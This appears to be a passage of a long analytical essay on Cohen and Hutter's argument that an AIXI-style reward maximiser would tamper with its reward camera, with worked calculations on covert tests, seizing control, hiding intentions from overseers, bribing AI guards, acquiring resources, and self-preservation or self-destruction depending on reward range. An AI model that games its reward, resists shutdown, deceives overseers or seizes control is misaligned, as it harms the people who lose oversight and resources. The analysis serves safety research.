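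This reply seems to miss the critics' argument, which is about what an agent does once it learns that it can edit its score. An honest player and a player who only wants points behave alike while the score tracks the game, but they differ after that discovery. Cohen's video-game example shows that a capable agent must learn from reward, but it doesn't show what the agent would do then.

The two sides also disagreed about people, most of whom do not seek the brain's reward signals regardless of the consequences. Cohen thought the critics were treating the human brain as a pure reinforcement learner and ignoring instincts, such as sexual attraction, that people do not have to learn from reward. The critics said he had misread them and their account included both learning by prediction and genetically fixed reward circuits. This disagreement does not affect the argument about AIXI, but it does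 affect how far that argument extends to trained systems.

### What a test is worth

The second assumption is that an advanced agent understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. Cohen expects this of agents unless their designers make a special effort to avoid it. He does not think it is inevitable, because he has designed an agent on paper that violates it. The assumption again holds for AIXI by definition, since the AIXI equation already includes what the agent would learn from each action.

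Suppose an agent gives the proximal hypothesis a credence of 0.001. It now receives a reward of 0.8 per step, and it would receive 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis were true and it controlled what the camera sees. It has a million steps left and does not discount. If the test confirms the proximal hypothesis, the agent gains 0.2 on each of about a million steps, or 200,000 in total. With a credence of 0.001, the expected gain is 200. The test takes one step, so the agent loses at most that step's reward of 0.8.

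In general, let $p$ be the credence in the proximal hypothesis, $r$ the present reward per step, $N$ the number of steps left and $c$ the cost of the test. If control would bring the full reward of 1, the agent tests when

$$p\,(1-r)\,N > c$$

Changing one number at a time gives quite different answers.

| Case | Expected gain | Cost of test | Does the agent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 | 0.8 | Yes |
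| Only five steps left | 0.001 | 0.8 | No |
| Credence of one in a billion | 0.0002 | 0.8 | No |
| Test takes 1,000 steps without reward | About 200 | 800 | No |

With the other numbers unchanged, a one-step test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 4,000 steps left. With a million steps left, it will give up as many as 250 steps of reward to run a test. Discounting has the same effect as shortening the agent's life. At $\gamma = 0.95$, all later steps together count for only as much as 19 undiscounted steps, so the credence would have to exceed about 0.21 for a one-step test to be worthwhile.

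A credence of 0.001 is far below the threshold for using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's formula puts that threshold at about 0.83 for an agent that receives a reward of 0.8 per step, because the formula assumes the agent either uses the box forever or never uses it. An agent that can try something once and go back to work if it fails needs much less confidence.

### Whether designers could make testing expensive

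The fourth assumption is that the agent loses little by running a test, whichever hypothesis is true. The sheet of paper easily meets this condition. If the paper reads 1, the agent expects a reward of 0.8 during the test under the distal hypothesis and 1 under the proximal hypothesis, so it loses only the effort of putting the paper there.

Cohen argues that guarding the camera would not be enough, because the agent needs only one test that sacrifices little reward. The designers would have to block every such test that a very capable agent could devise. They would also have to prevent accidents. If the program that reads the digits sometimes mistakes an 8 for a 3, the agent gets the result of a test without running one. It could dismiss a single misreading as noise, but a regular pattern would show that the reward depends on the program's reading rather than the number on the box.

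A better defence may be the threat of being switched off. In an essay republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter say that a rational agent should test both possibilities if it can do so without risking much reward. Suppose the test carries a probability $q$ that people notice and shut the agent down for good. The expected loss is then about $q\,r\,N$, which grows with the number of steps left just as the expected gain does. The number of steps cancels, and the test is worthwhile only if

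$$q < \frac{p\,(1-r)}{r}$$

In the example this is 0.00025, or one in 4,000. A longer horizon makes the agent willing to give up a fixed amount of reward for a test, but not more willing to risk everything on one. An agent with a low credence in the proximal hypothesis would therefore need a test that almost certainly goes unnoticed. A very advanced agent may well find one, but that is harder than finding a test that sacrifices little reward.

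Cohen later noticed that the argument also assumes the agent can test between the two hypotheses. If an agent stops receiving rewards, knows this, and tries to maximise the reward it would have received, both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything it will ever see. It therefore has nothing to test and would give weight to both. In the thought experiment, it would put a sheet of paper reading 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also working to raise the number on the box. An agent designed this way can no longer correct its understanding of the goal. Cohen treats the omission as a technicality, because an impossible test has an infinite cost and so already violates the fourth assumption. He says that he could have made the argument clearer by stating two separate assumptions.

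### Whether shorter programs favour the box or the camera

The third assumption is that an advanced agent has no large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis over the proximal one. For AIXI, the bias comes from program length. The credence of 0.001 assumed so far corresponds to a hypothesis whose program is about ten bits longer than its rival's.

The value-of-testing formula shows how much bias prevents a test. With a million steps left, a reward of 0.8 and a test that forfeits 0.8, the agent stops testing when its credence falls below four in a million, or about 18 extra bits. Each further bit halves the credence, so the horizon must double to compensate. With a hundred extra bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, the agent would need some $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps left to justify a test. The assumption of "no large bias" is therefore easier to violate than it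 sounds.

In chess, the bias strongly favours the distal hypothesis. If an agent has only seen chessboards, the distal program need only describe a chessboard and a rule that rewards winning. The proximal program has to describe a planet, a computer on that planet that simulates the game, and a memory cell that records the winner. Both fit the agent's history, but the second is far longer. Cohen agrees that his third assumption fails here, and that such an agent would rationally spend no time on a test. It is also hard to see how the agent could carry one out by moving chess pieces.

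The advantage shrinks when the agent works in the physical world. A robot that has to handle cameras, cables and computers needs a model of them anyway, so both programs model the box, the camera and everything around them, and differ only in where they read the reward. The proximal program may even be shorter. Both programs must compute the camera's image because it is part of the agent's observation, and reading the digits from that image may take fewer instructions than locating the box. Nobody has calculated these lengths for a realistic world, and they depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Program length therefore gives no general reason to expect the agent to favour the distal hypothesis once its model of the world is rich.

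Designers could try to keep the agent's world simple. Cohen mentions AlphaTensor, which searches a small mathematical space for faster ways to multiply matrices. Its results are useful outside that space, but it never has to model anything outside it. He doubts that developers will keep very advanced agents in such toy worlds, because those agents could identify useful toy problems better than people. He also expects developers to give many agents ready-made models of the real world, much as they now start from pre-trained models. These are predictions about what developers will find convenient, and a cautious developer could decide otherwise.

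Cohen also argues, without relying on program length, that an agent that dismisses the proximal hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less capable. This argument is persuasive against a general habit of ignoring possibilities, but weaker against a bias that designers aim at this one hypothesis without affecting the rest of the agent's learning.

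### Whether punishing tampering would help

One way to create such a bias would be to show the agent examples of tampering and mark them as wrong. During training, the designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera and press a button to signal that the resulting number does not count as reward. On Hear This Idea, Cohen says that this would leave the distal hypothesis unchanged. The proximal hypothesis would become that the reward equals the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. It would still fit all the data, but its program would be slightly longer.

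A slightly longer program could stop the agent from testing. If the exception takes ten bits to state, the credence in the example falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. The expected gain from a test falls from 200 to 0.2, which is less than the 0.8 it would give up, so the agent no longer tests. An agent with ten million steps left would still test, since its expected gain would be 2. Cohen thinks designers might be able to increase the difference in complexity by repeating moves of this kind, and would like researchers to find out whether the approach is reasonable.

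Punishing the agent with a reward of 0 whenever people catch it tampering has another weakness, because the zero is itself a reward and arrives through the same channel. From it, the agent can infer that people enter a zero when they see a sheet of paper in front of the camera. This proximal hypothesis includes the people, and it gives the agent a reason not to tamper only while they can see the tampering and respond.

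Automatic detection has the same weakness. In his forum post, Cohen imagines designers who never give a reward above 0.9, so that any plan with a predicted reward of 1 must involve tampering. If they penalise such plans, the agent will look for the highest-reward plans that avoid the penalty. In the worked example, a ceiling of 0.9 reduces the gain from 0.2 to 0.1 per step and the expected value of a test from 200 to 100, which is still far more than the reward lost by running it. Cohen sees more promise in using a detector to shut the agent down, as long as the agent does not learn to plan around it.

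### From a successful test to control

If the test succeeds, the agent learns that it can raise its reward by changing what the camera sees. But if it immediately taped up a number, people would take the paper down or switch the agent off, and the high reward would end. The same would happen if the agent overwrote its reward in memory, which the interviewers suggested would be much easier than taking over the world. Cohen agrees that it would be easier, but says it would be a poor plan for an agent with a long horizon unless the agent could also stop people from reversing the change. The plan with the highest expected reward combines the change with lasting control over anyone who could undo it.

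The fifth assumption is that such control is possible. Cohen's general rule is that if we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about. This inference is weak, because the lack of an impossibility proof is little evidence that something is feasible. One of the interviewers added that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed.

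Cohen's argument assumes that an agent could do a lot with modest means. An agent that can only write text might persuade someone to run a program for it, and the program could do things the agent cannot do directly. He cites a role-playing experiment from 2002 in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that wanted wider access to the world. Two of the three people who played its operators gave in, although all had expected to refuse. This is little more than an anecdote, since there were only three participants and a human played the AI, but it counts against the idea that a text channel is obviously safe. Cohen accepts that the assumption can fail, for example if designers seal the agent and its operator in a room together until the agent's horizon ends.

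The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible. Here the opponents are the people who want to keep control of the reward. The condition "if winning is possible" leaves open how much more skilled the agent must be. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and people would start with control of nearly all the infrastructure. Cohen answers this objection largely by definition, because he is only talking about agents advanced enough to overcome such a disadvantage. He says that anyone who doubts such agents will ever exist should raise that doubt directly.

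People might also use other AI systems to guard the agent. Cohen considers guards that are more capable than people but less capable than the agent. If the guards also maximise reward over a long horizon, the agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could make a similar arrangement, because the defences that protect one reward channel could protect both. The designers could instead reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen expects this to fail as soon as either agent gains an advantage.

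Cohen's reply works only against guards that themselves satisfy the earlier assumptions. A guard that cares only about the next five rewards, or that does not pursue reward at all, has no reason to accept the offer. The designers would still have to make the guard capable enough to be effective without giving it the same incentive, but Cohen's argument does not show that they can't.

### How likely Cohen thinks the assumptions are

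Cohen also assigned probabilities to his assumptions in an entry for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. He considered a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents with long horizons and do not deliberately avoid any of the assumptions. For each assumption, he estimated the probability that it would fail for at least a given share of those agents. He deliberately chose figures more favourable to survival than his actual beliefs.

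| Assumption | Fails for at least this share of agents | Cohen's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses as well as people do | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Plans rationally under uncertainty | 40%, 80%, 90% | 40%, 10%, 5% |
| 3. Has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis | 35%, 75%, 90% | 25%, 10%, 3% |
| 4. Can test cheaply | 30%, 70%, 90% | 30%, 10%, 3% |
| 5. Can gain control | 10% | 15% |
| 6. Beats weaker opponents | 1% | 5% |

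He thinks it fairly likely that some agents will violate at least one of the argument's six assumptions. But he also thinks a single agent that satisfies all six is enough for catastrophe, and he gives only a 10 per cent chance that none of these agents will satisfy all six.

He then adds other routes to survival: 20 per cent for laws that governments successfully enforce, 28 per cent for a small group that stops everyone else, and 3 per cent for a world in which almost nobody is careless. Together with the 10 per cent, these come to 61 per cent, which leaves a risk of at least 39 per cent that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Adding the figures assumes that no two routes could occur together, which overstates the chance of survival if they can. Even so, 39 per cent is a minimum only if his list of routes is complete and none of his figures is too low, and he has little except his own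 judgement to support either assumption.

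## Survival, power and death

An agent that has secured its camera receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so it can raise its expected total only by making the reward last longer. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that it could always do more to achieve this. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore want to build a fortress around the camera, and it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford summary adds that if the agent became powerful enough to win this competition, people would have no energy left for needs such as growing food.

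### Small gains that cost nothing

If the agent has a million steps left, and each step carries a one-in-a-million risk that something ends the reward for good, it can expect about 632,000 steps of reward. In this example, the agent also halves the risk each time it doubles the energy it spends on defence.

| Energy spent on defence | Expected steps of reward | Gain from doubling the energy again |
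|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 632,000 | 155,000 |
| 32 units | 984,500 | 7,700 |
| 1,024 units | 999,500 | 240 |
| 262,144 units | 999,998 | 0.95 |

The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. An agent that had to give up one step of reward for each doubling would stop at 262,144 units. The agent in the fortress gives up no reward, because the 1 stays in front of the camera whatever else the agent does, so even a tiny gain is a reason to continue.

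Discounting makes the gains smaller without turning them into losses. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the first doubling is worth only about 0.0002 of one step's reward. The agent would still pursue it if doing so lost no reward, but it would give up a step of reward for it only if its effective horizon were longer than about 1,400 steps.

The calculation leaves out the risk of acquiring the energy. Seizing a power station could provoke people into destroying the camera, and an agent that expected this might do better not to seize it. This objection matters most while people can still fight back, because after that the agent has little reason for restraint.

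### Whether the agent would fall idle

*Did you check the claim that we have something dangerously unfriendly?*, an online forum discussion of AIXI, considers three things the agent might do after seizing the button that delivers its reward. It might do nothing except press the button, build a spaceship and fly somewhere with plenty of solar power, or kill all humans so that nobody could switch it off. One contributor thinks that killing everyone would protect the button best but would also be more likely to fail. That contributor expects AIXI just to press the button until its electricity runs out, though it could do a lot of damage before it reached that state.

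One contributor argues that the agent would be idle because every plan that includes pressing the button brings the same maximum reward, so it has no reason to do anything else. Another participant replied that AIXI plans for the long term and would therefore care whether the reward continues. The first contributor also argues that AIXI does not recognise its own hardware as part of itself, which is a separate problem.

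The reply seems right but incomplete. The plans tie only if the agent is certain that the reward will last, and AIXI never is. Its mixture always contains programs that fit the whole history but predict that the reward will stop next week unless somebody repairs the power supply. It also contains programs in which the repair itself stops the reward. Which possibility counts for more depends on the agent's evidence. An agent that understands power supplies would know that they fail, so it would repair them. Idleness is more plausible for an agent that knows little about the machine it runs on.

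The agent might also reduce what it has to protect to a small loop that produces a constant reward. The loop could run on very little power and be easier to hide than a fortress. Survival would then take fewer resources, but the loop would still need power and repairs for as long as future rewards count.

Hutter treats the question as open. In "ASI Safety via AIXI", a 2024 keynote at the Australian AI Safety Forum about artificial superintelligence (ASI), he conjectured that an agent would go on preserving itself and acquiring resources even after wireheading, and he invited doctoral students to prove or disprove this. That is more cautious than the essay he wrote with Cohen two years earlier. In his 2012 survey, Hutter had called AIXI's behaviour in human society "essentially unexplored terrain".

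If an agent knows its environment, we can calculate whether a precaution helps, as in the table above. A proof for AIXI is missing because it would have to show that precautions raise the expected reward under AIXI's own beliefs, which depend on its history and its prior. The informal argument gives good grounds to expect resource acquisition from an agent with an accurate model of the physical world, but it does not cover every agent that fits the definition of AIXI.

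### How patience changes the plan

The motive to survive can arise before any tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the agent to a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and later realises it is strong enough to take the fish from the trainer's hands. An agent that foresees a similar chance to seize its reward has a reason to keep running until then, gather power in the meantime and hide its intentions. Afterwards, it would also need electricity and spare parts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure.

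How long the agent waits depends on how much it values the future. The table below compares three plans for an agent that now earns 0.8 per step by honest work. The middle column shows the expected total for an agent that has a million steps left and does not discount, and the last column shows it for one that discounts at $\gamma = 0.95$.

| Plan | Patient agent | Impatient agent |
|---|---|---|
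| Work honestly for 0.8 per step | 800,000 | 16 |
| Tamper openly for 1 per step, with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step that people switch the agent off for good | About 1,000 | 19.6 |
| Try to take control first, with a 10 per cent chance of success, then receive 1 per step | 100,000 | 2 |

The impatient agent tampers at once, and people will probably stop it within a few thousand steps. The patient agent works honestly because it has far more to lose. It tries to take control only when its chance of success is above 80 per cent. Even then, it waits as long as that chance is growing by more than about one in five million per step, because it loses at most 0.2 in reward by working honestly for one more step, while each extra one-in-a-million chance of success is worth about 1.

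During this time, its overseers see only good work. A patient agent's good record is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with more power, while an impatient agent reveals the problem early. This supports the argument of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which assumes that the agent maximises the sum of its rewards "to the end of times". But the same calculation shows that the argument depends on that assumption, because an agent with a short enough horizon would gain nothing from a takeover that needs long preparation.

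If the agent has unlimited time and does not discount future rewards, it may have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, gives an example in which the agent can collect a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ by acting at step $t$. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step would always earn more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

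### Death as missing probability

So far, the end of the reward has counted as a loss to the agent. Whether it is one depends on the value of having no future at all, and AIXI's definition settles this in an indirect way. AIXI's beliefs form a semimeasure, so the probabilities of its possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die:

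$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the action the agent has just taken and $e$ ranges over the percepts that might follow. If the probabilities of these percepts sum to 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying at this step, which means that no percept arrives. The agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so without a new percept it can never act again.

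One could also define death as a state that the agent can never leave, where it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions lead to the same behaviour if the reward in the death state is 0. The agent's expected reward is a sum of possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability, and neither a missing percept nor a percept with a reward of 0 adds anything to this sum. AIXI therefore values death at 0, although its definition doesn't specify that value, and it can plan around death without an explicit concept of it.

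### What happens when every reward drops by 1

Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. An agent that prefers 0.6 per step to 0.5 will still prefer the first option if 1 is subtracted from both, making them −0.4 and −0.5. Death is an exception because its value stays at 0 when the rewards change. The next table shows an agent that can either live for ten more steps, with an original reward of 0.6 per step, or die now.

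| Subtracted from every reward | Reward per step | Value of living | Value of dying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | Live |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Live |
| 1 | −0.4 | −4 | 0 | Die |

Martin and colleagues prove general versions of the first and last rows for AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, and at least one available action leads to some positive reward, AIμ never takes an action that means certain and immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The choice of reward range therefore controls how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. Programmers use a similar effect when they give a maze-solving program a small penalty for every step to make it reach the exit sooner.

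This reversal happens only because the value of death stays at 0 when the other rewards are lowered. If designers instead included death in the model as an explicit state and subtracted 1 from its reward too, death would be worth −1 per step and life −0.4, so the agent would again choose to live.

The theorems also don't cover gambles. An agent with positive rewards avoids certain death, but it may still risk its life for a large enough reward. In another example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action ends the interaction half the time and gives a reward of 2 if the agent survives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before ($\gamma = 0.5$). Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3, so the agent plays safe. The two would tie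 if the risky action's reward were 3. At $\gamma = 0.95$ that reward would have to be 21 for a tie, because future rewards count for more and the agent loses more by dying.

The reward range also changes what the agent does after it has tampered. With rewards between −1 and 0, perfect tampering brings a reward of 0 per step, the same value as death. If there is any chance that people will retake the camera and make the rewards negative again, certain death is slightly better. This agent would therefore end itself in response to the same small risks that would lead an agent with positive rewards to build a fortress.

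### Why a survivor grows confident

AIXI does not know its true environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. But it can never experience its own death, and this skews what it learns.

Every risky environment has a safe twin that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Rescaling the percept probabilities at each step so that they sum to one gives the twin. AIXI's mixture contains both environments. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe twin gains weight relative to the risky environment, because it assigned survival a higher probability. Only death could shift weight back towards the risky environment, and the agent learns nothing after it dies.

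Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent initially assigns equal probability to this environment and to an otherwise identical one that never kills it.

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated chance of dying next | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

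Only about one agent in 200 would survive the 50 steps needed to reach the last row. Those that do have applied Bayes' rule correctly but still badly underestimate their risk of death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it actually takes falls to zero in the long run, whether or not that path is dangerous.

Merely staying alive does not convince AIXI that it is immortal. An agent becomes convinced that apparent risks were harmless only by taking them and surviving. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. While the agent stays, an environment with a deadly cliff and an otherwise identical one with a harmless cliff predict exactly the same percepts, so their relative weights do not change. If the agent started with equal belief in the two, it will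 still have equal belief after a million safe steps.

Whether the agent jumps depends on what it expects to gain. If staying gives a reward of 0.6 per step and a harmless jump would lead to 1 per step for the rest of its life, jumping is worthwhile only if the agent assigns a probability above 60 per cent to surviving. As with the risk of being shut down for tampering, having more time does not change this threshold.

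If being switched off means that the agent receives no more percepts, then each time it tampers and survives, it has more reason to believe that tampering is safe. An overseer's threat to switch the agent off therefore works best if the agent has never tampered.

### An agent that prefers to end itself

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device. Philosophers and engineers had already proposed tripwires, which shut a system down when it meets a condition that indicates danger. A very capable agent might find a way around any condition its designers write down. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition. It would do its best to make its rewards less negative, and as soon as it could destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Hutter presented the idea again in his 2024 keynote.

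The idea is appealing because the agent would have no motive to disable the device, since shutting down would be its own best option. But the device responds to the agent's ability to destroy itself, not to its ability to harm people. A program that can delete files might end itself long before it could threaten anyone, and would be useless. An agent in a well-guarded data centre might become dangerous to people before it could destroy itself. Designers would have to make self-destruction difficult enough for the agent to be useful, but easy enough for it to shut down before it became dangerous. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

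People also have a reason to keep a useful agent running, which could bring back the conflict the device is supposed to avoid. A contributor to *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter’s ASI Safety via suicide?*, a forum thread about the keynote, argues that the agent might overpower its operators to stop them forcing it to go on existing. The point is sound, although the contributor was not an AI safety researcher and had not watched the whole talk.

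An agent that receives a reward of −0.4 per step, and expects its operators to keep it running for another 1,000 steps, faces a total of −400. If it destroys itself now and there is a 90 per cent chance that the operators will restore it from a backup, its expected total is still −360. If it first spends 100 steps making sure that nobody can restore it, its total is only −40. That preparation might only involve deleting the backups, but it might also involve disabling the operators. These totals apply only if the agent counts the restored copy's rewards as its own, which depends on how it models its own hardware.

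If the reward channel can carry a 0, the agent may find it easier to tamper with its rewards and send itself zeros than to destroy itself. It would then have only a slight preference for death. Designers could respond by capping the channel's rewards at −0.1, so that even perfect tampering would be worse than certain death. This works only if the agent cannot alter the channel itself.

Each time AIXI tries to destroy itself and survives, it becomes less confident that the method can work. It might then give up, or try something more drastic that also endangers people. The theorem about seeking death does not cover this case, because it applies to an agent that already knows which actions are fatal.

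The same forum contributor also objects that other developers will build stronger systems without the device, and that systems with explicit reward ranges may not be able to compete with commercial models. These objections are reasons to doubt that anyone would adopt the device. They would apply to almost any safety measure that makes a system less useful.

### Ignorance instead of death

The reversal between seeking and avoiding death depends on interpreting missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions this interpretation. The probability goes missing because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to happen when the agent is in danger of dying.

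They propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance. If the known percepts have a total probability of 0.9, the agent knows nothing about how to distribute the remaining 0.1. In place of a single probability distribution, it has a whole set of them, one for each way of assigning what is missing. Mathematicians call this a credal set. The agent then needs a rule for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, and Wyeth and Hutter study one that judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. Its value is the Choquet integral, which for bounded rewards is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives:

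$$\oint f\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)}\int f\,dp$$

In this formula, $f$ is the total discounted reward, and $\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the set of distributions that give every event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does.

A one-step choice shows the difference this makes. Rewards can range from 0 to 1. A safe action gives a reward of 0.7 for certain. An uncertain action gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.3, leaving 0.1 of the probability unassigned. The table also includes an older remedy, Solomonoff normalisation, which roughly means ignoring the programs that stop producing output and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

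| Action and treatment of the missing 0.1 | Original value | Value after subtracting 1 from every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Uncertain action, missing part means death | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| Uncertain action, missing part means the worst reward | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| Uncertain action, rescaled | 0.73 | −0.27 |

The agent's choice depends on the reward range only if the missing part means death. In that case, the agent chooses the safe action at first and the uncertain one after the subtraction. If the missing part means the worst reward, the agent chooses the safe action both times, because the worst reward falls by 1 along with all the others. With rescaling, it chooses the uncertain action both times.

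With the usual rewards, between 0 and some maximum, death and the worst case both have a value of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the standard value of a policy is then the same under both interpretations, so their proposal leaves ordinary AIXI unchanged. The interpretations can give different values when 0 is not the lowest possible reward, and the worst-case rule can then be the less cautious one. In the earlier example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action either gives 2 or ends the interaction, so the lowest possible reward is 1. If the interaction ends, the worst-case rule therefore assumes a reward of 1 at every later step, as much as the safe action would have given. This raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, so the agent now prefers it to the safe action, which has a value of 1.

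Wyeth and Hutter find one technical advantage in the worst-case rule. A program can approximate the resulting value from below with increasing accuracy, but it cannot always do this for the death-based value when some rewards are negative. They describe their analysis as exploratory and point out that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. A better-justified way of rescaling the probabilities might be preferable to both interpretations.

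Whether an agent that is supposed to end itself will do so depends on how it interprets its own destruction. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output when its machine stops, and others go on printing percepts with the lowest possible reward. The agent has never seen its machine stop, so both kinds can fit its history. With rewards between 0 and 1, both kinds give destruction a value of 0. With rewards between −1 and 0, the programs that stop make destruction the best outcome, and those that continue make it the worst. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first range into the second, but it does not determine which kind of program has more weight.

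## How the choice of prior changes behaviour

A program's weight depends on its length, and its length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. A program that takes 100 bits on one machine may take 300 on another. Hutter's theory doesn't specify a machine, so "AIXI" refers to a family of agents, one for each machine. The choice of machine can completely change what an agent does, though it makes little difference to a predictor.

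### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

Switching from one machine to another lengthens any program by at most the length of a translator. If the shortest program for a sequence is 1,000 bits long on one machine and 1,200 on another, the bound on a predictor's total squared error rises from 347 to 416, which is a small increase over an infinite sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee.

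A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one against the true program, and each new symbol is twice as likely under the true program as under its rival. After 20 symbols, the odds are about even. An agent gets no such correction about actions it avoids. For example, a cleaning robot that wrongly expects disaster if it enters an office will stay out, so it never gets evidence against its belief.

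### A machine that makes all actions equal

Leike and Hutter construct two universal Turing machines on which AIXI behaves badly. The simpler one gives what they call the indifference prior and applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks are equally long, so they have equal weight, and each action is as likely to be flipped as not.

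In the earlier choice between two programs, the expected reward was 0.4 for L and 0.2 for R. With the mask, it is 0.3 for both. Finding out that the first action was flipped doesn't help, because a separate bit determines whether the next one is flipped. Every policy therefore has the same expected total, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

This machine is contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime exceeds the mask's length.

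### The dogmatic prior

Their other machine is more troubling because it differs so little from an ordinary one. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

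$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight through $\xi$. After rescaling, the agent gives $\nu$ weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and under $\pi$ the cleaning robot cleans only the corridor, which earns 0.3 per step. Cleaning the offices as well would in fact earn 0.8.

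| Hypothesis | Share of belief | Reward per step for keeping to the corridor | Reward per step for entering an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any departure ends all reward | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ordinary universal mixture | 0.01 | 0.3 | At most 1 |
| Average | | 0.3 | At most 0.01 |

The robot keeps to the corridor. A single visit to an office would refute $\nu$, but the robot never makes one. While it stays in the corridor, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so the shares in the table never change. Leike and Hutter prove that the agent follows $\pi$ for as long as the reward it expects from doing so exceeds $\varepsilon$.

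The dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even at a prediction task where it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If the prior is built around a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI never tries anything better and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

Very little bias is enough to produce this. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Seven extra bits would raise a predictor's bound on total squared error by about 2.4.

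A dogmatic prior could also stop AIXI from tampering. If $\pi$ never touches the camera that delivers the reward, the agent never tests what touching it would do. Seven bits are enough to deter a test here, compared with about 18 in the earlier calculation, because this agent expects to lose all its future reward if it runs a test, not just one step's worth. But to use the prior this way, designers would have to write $\pi$ as a program, and if they could write one that did the job well and safely, they could run that program instead.

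### What remains of "perfectly rational"

AIXI has the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence only if the agent and the scale use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary scale, a result they title "Some AIXIs are stupid". Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score almost as high as AIXI if the scale's machine is chosen to suit it.

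A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and this result doesn't depend on weights. It still doesn't avoid this problem, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

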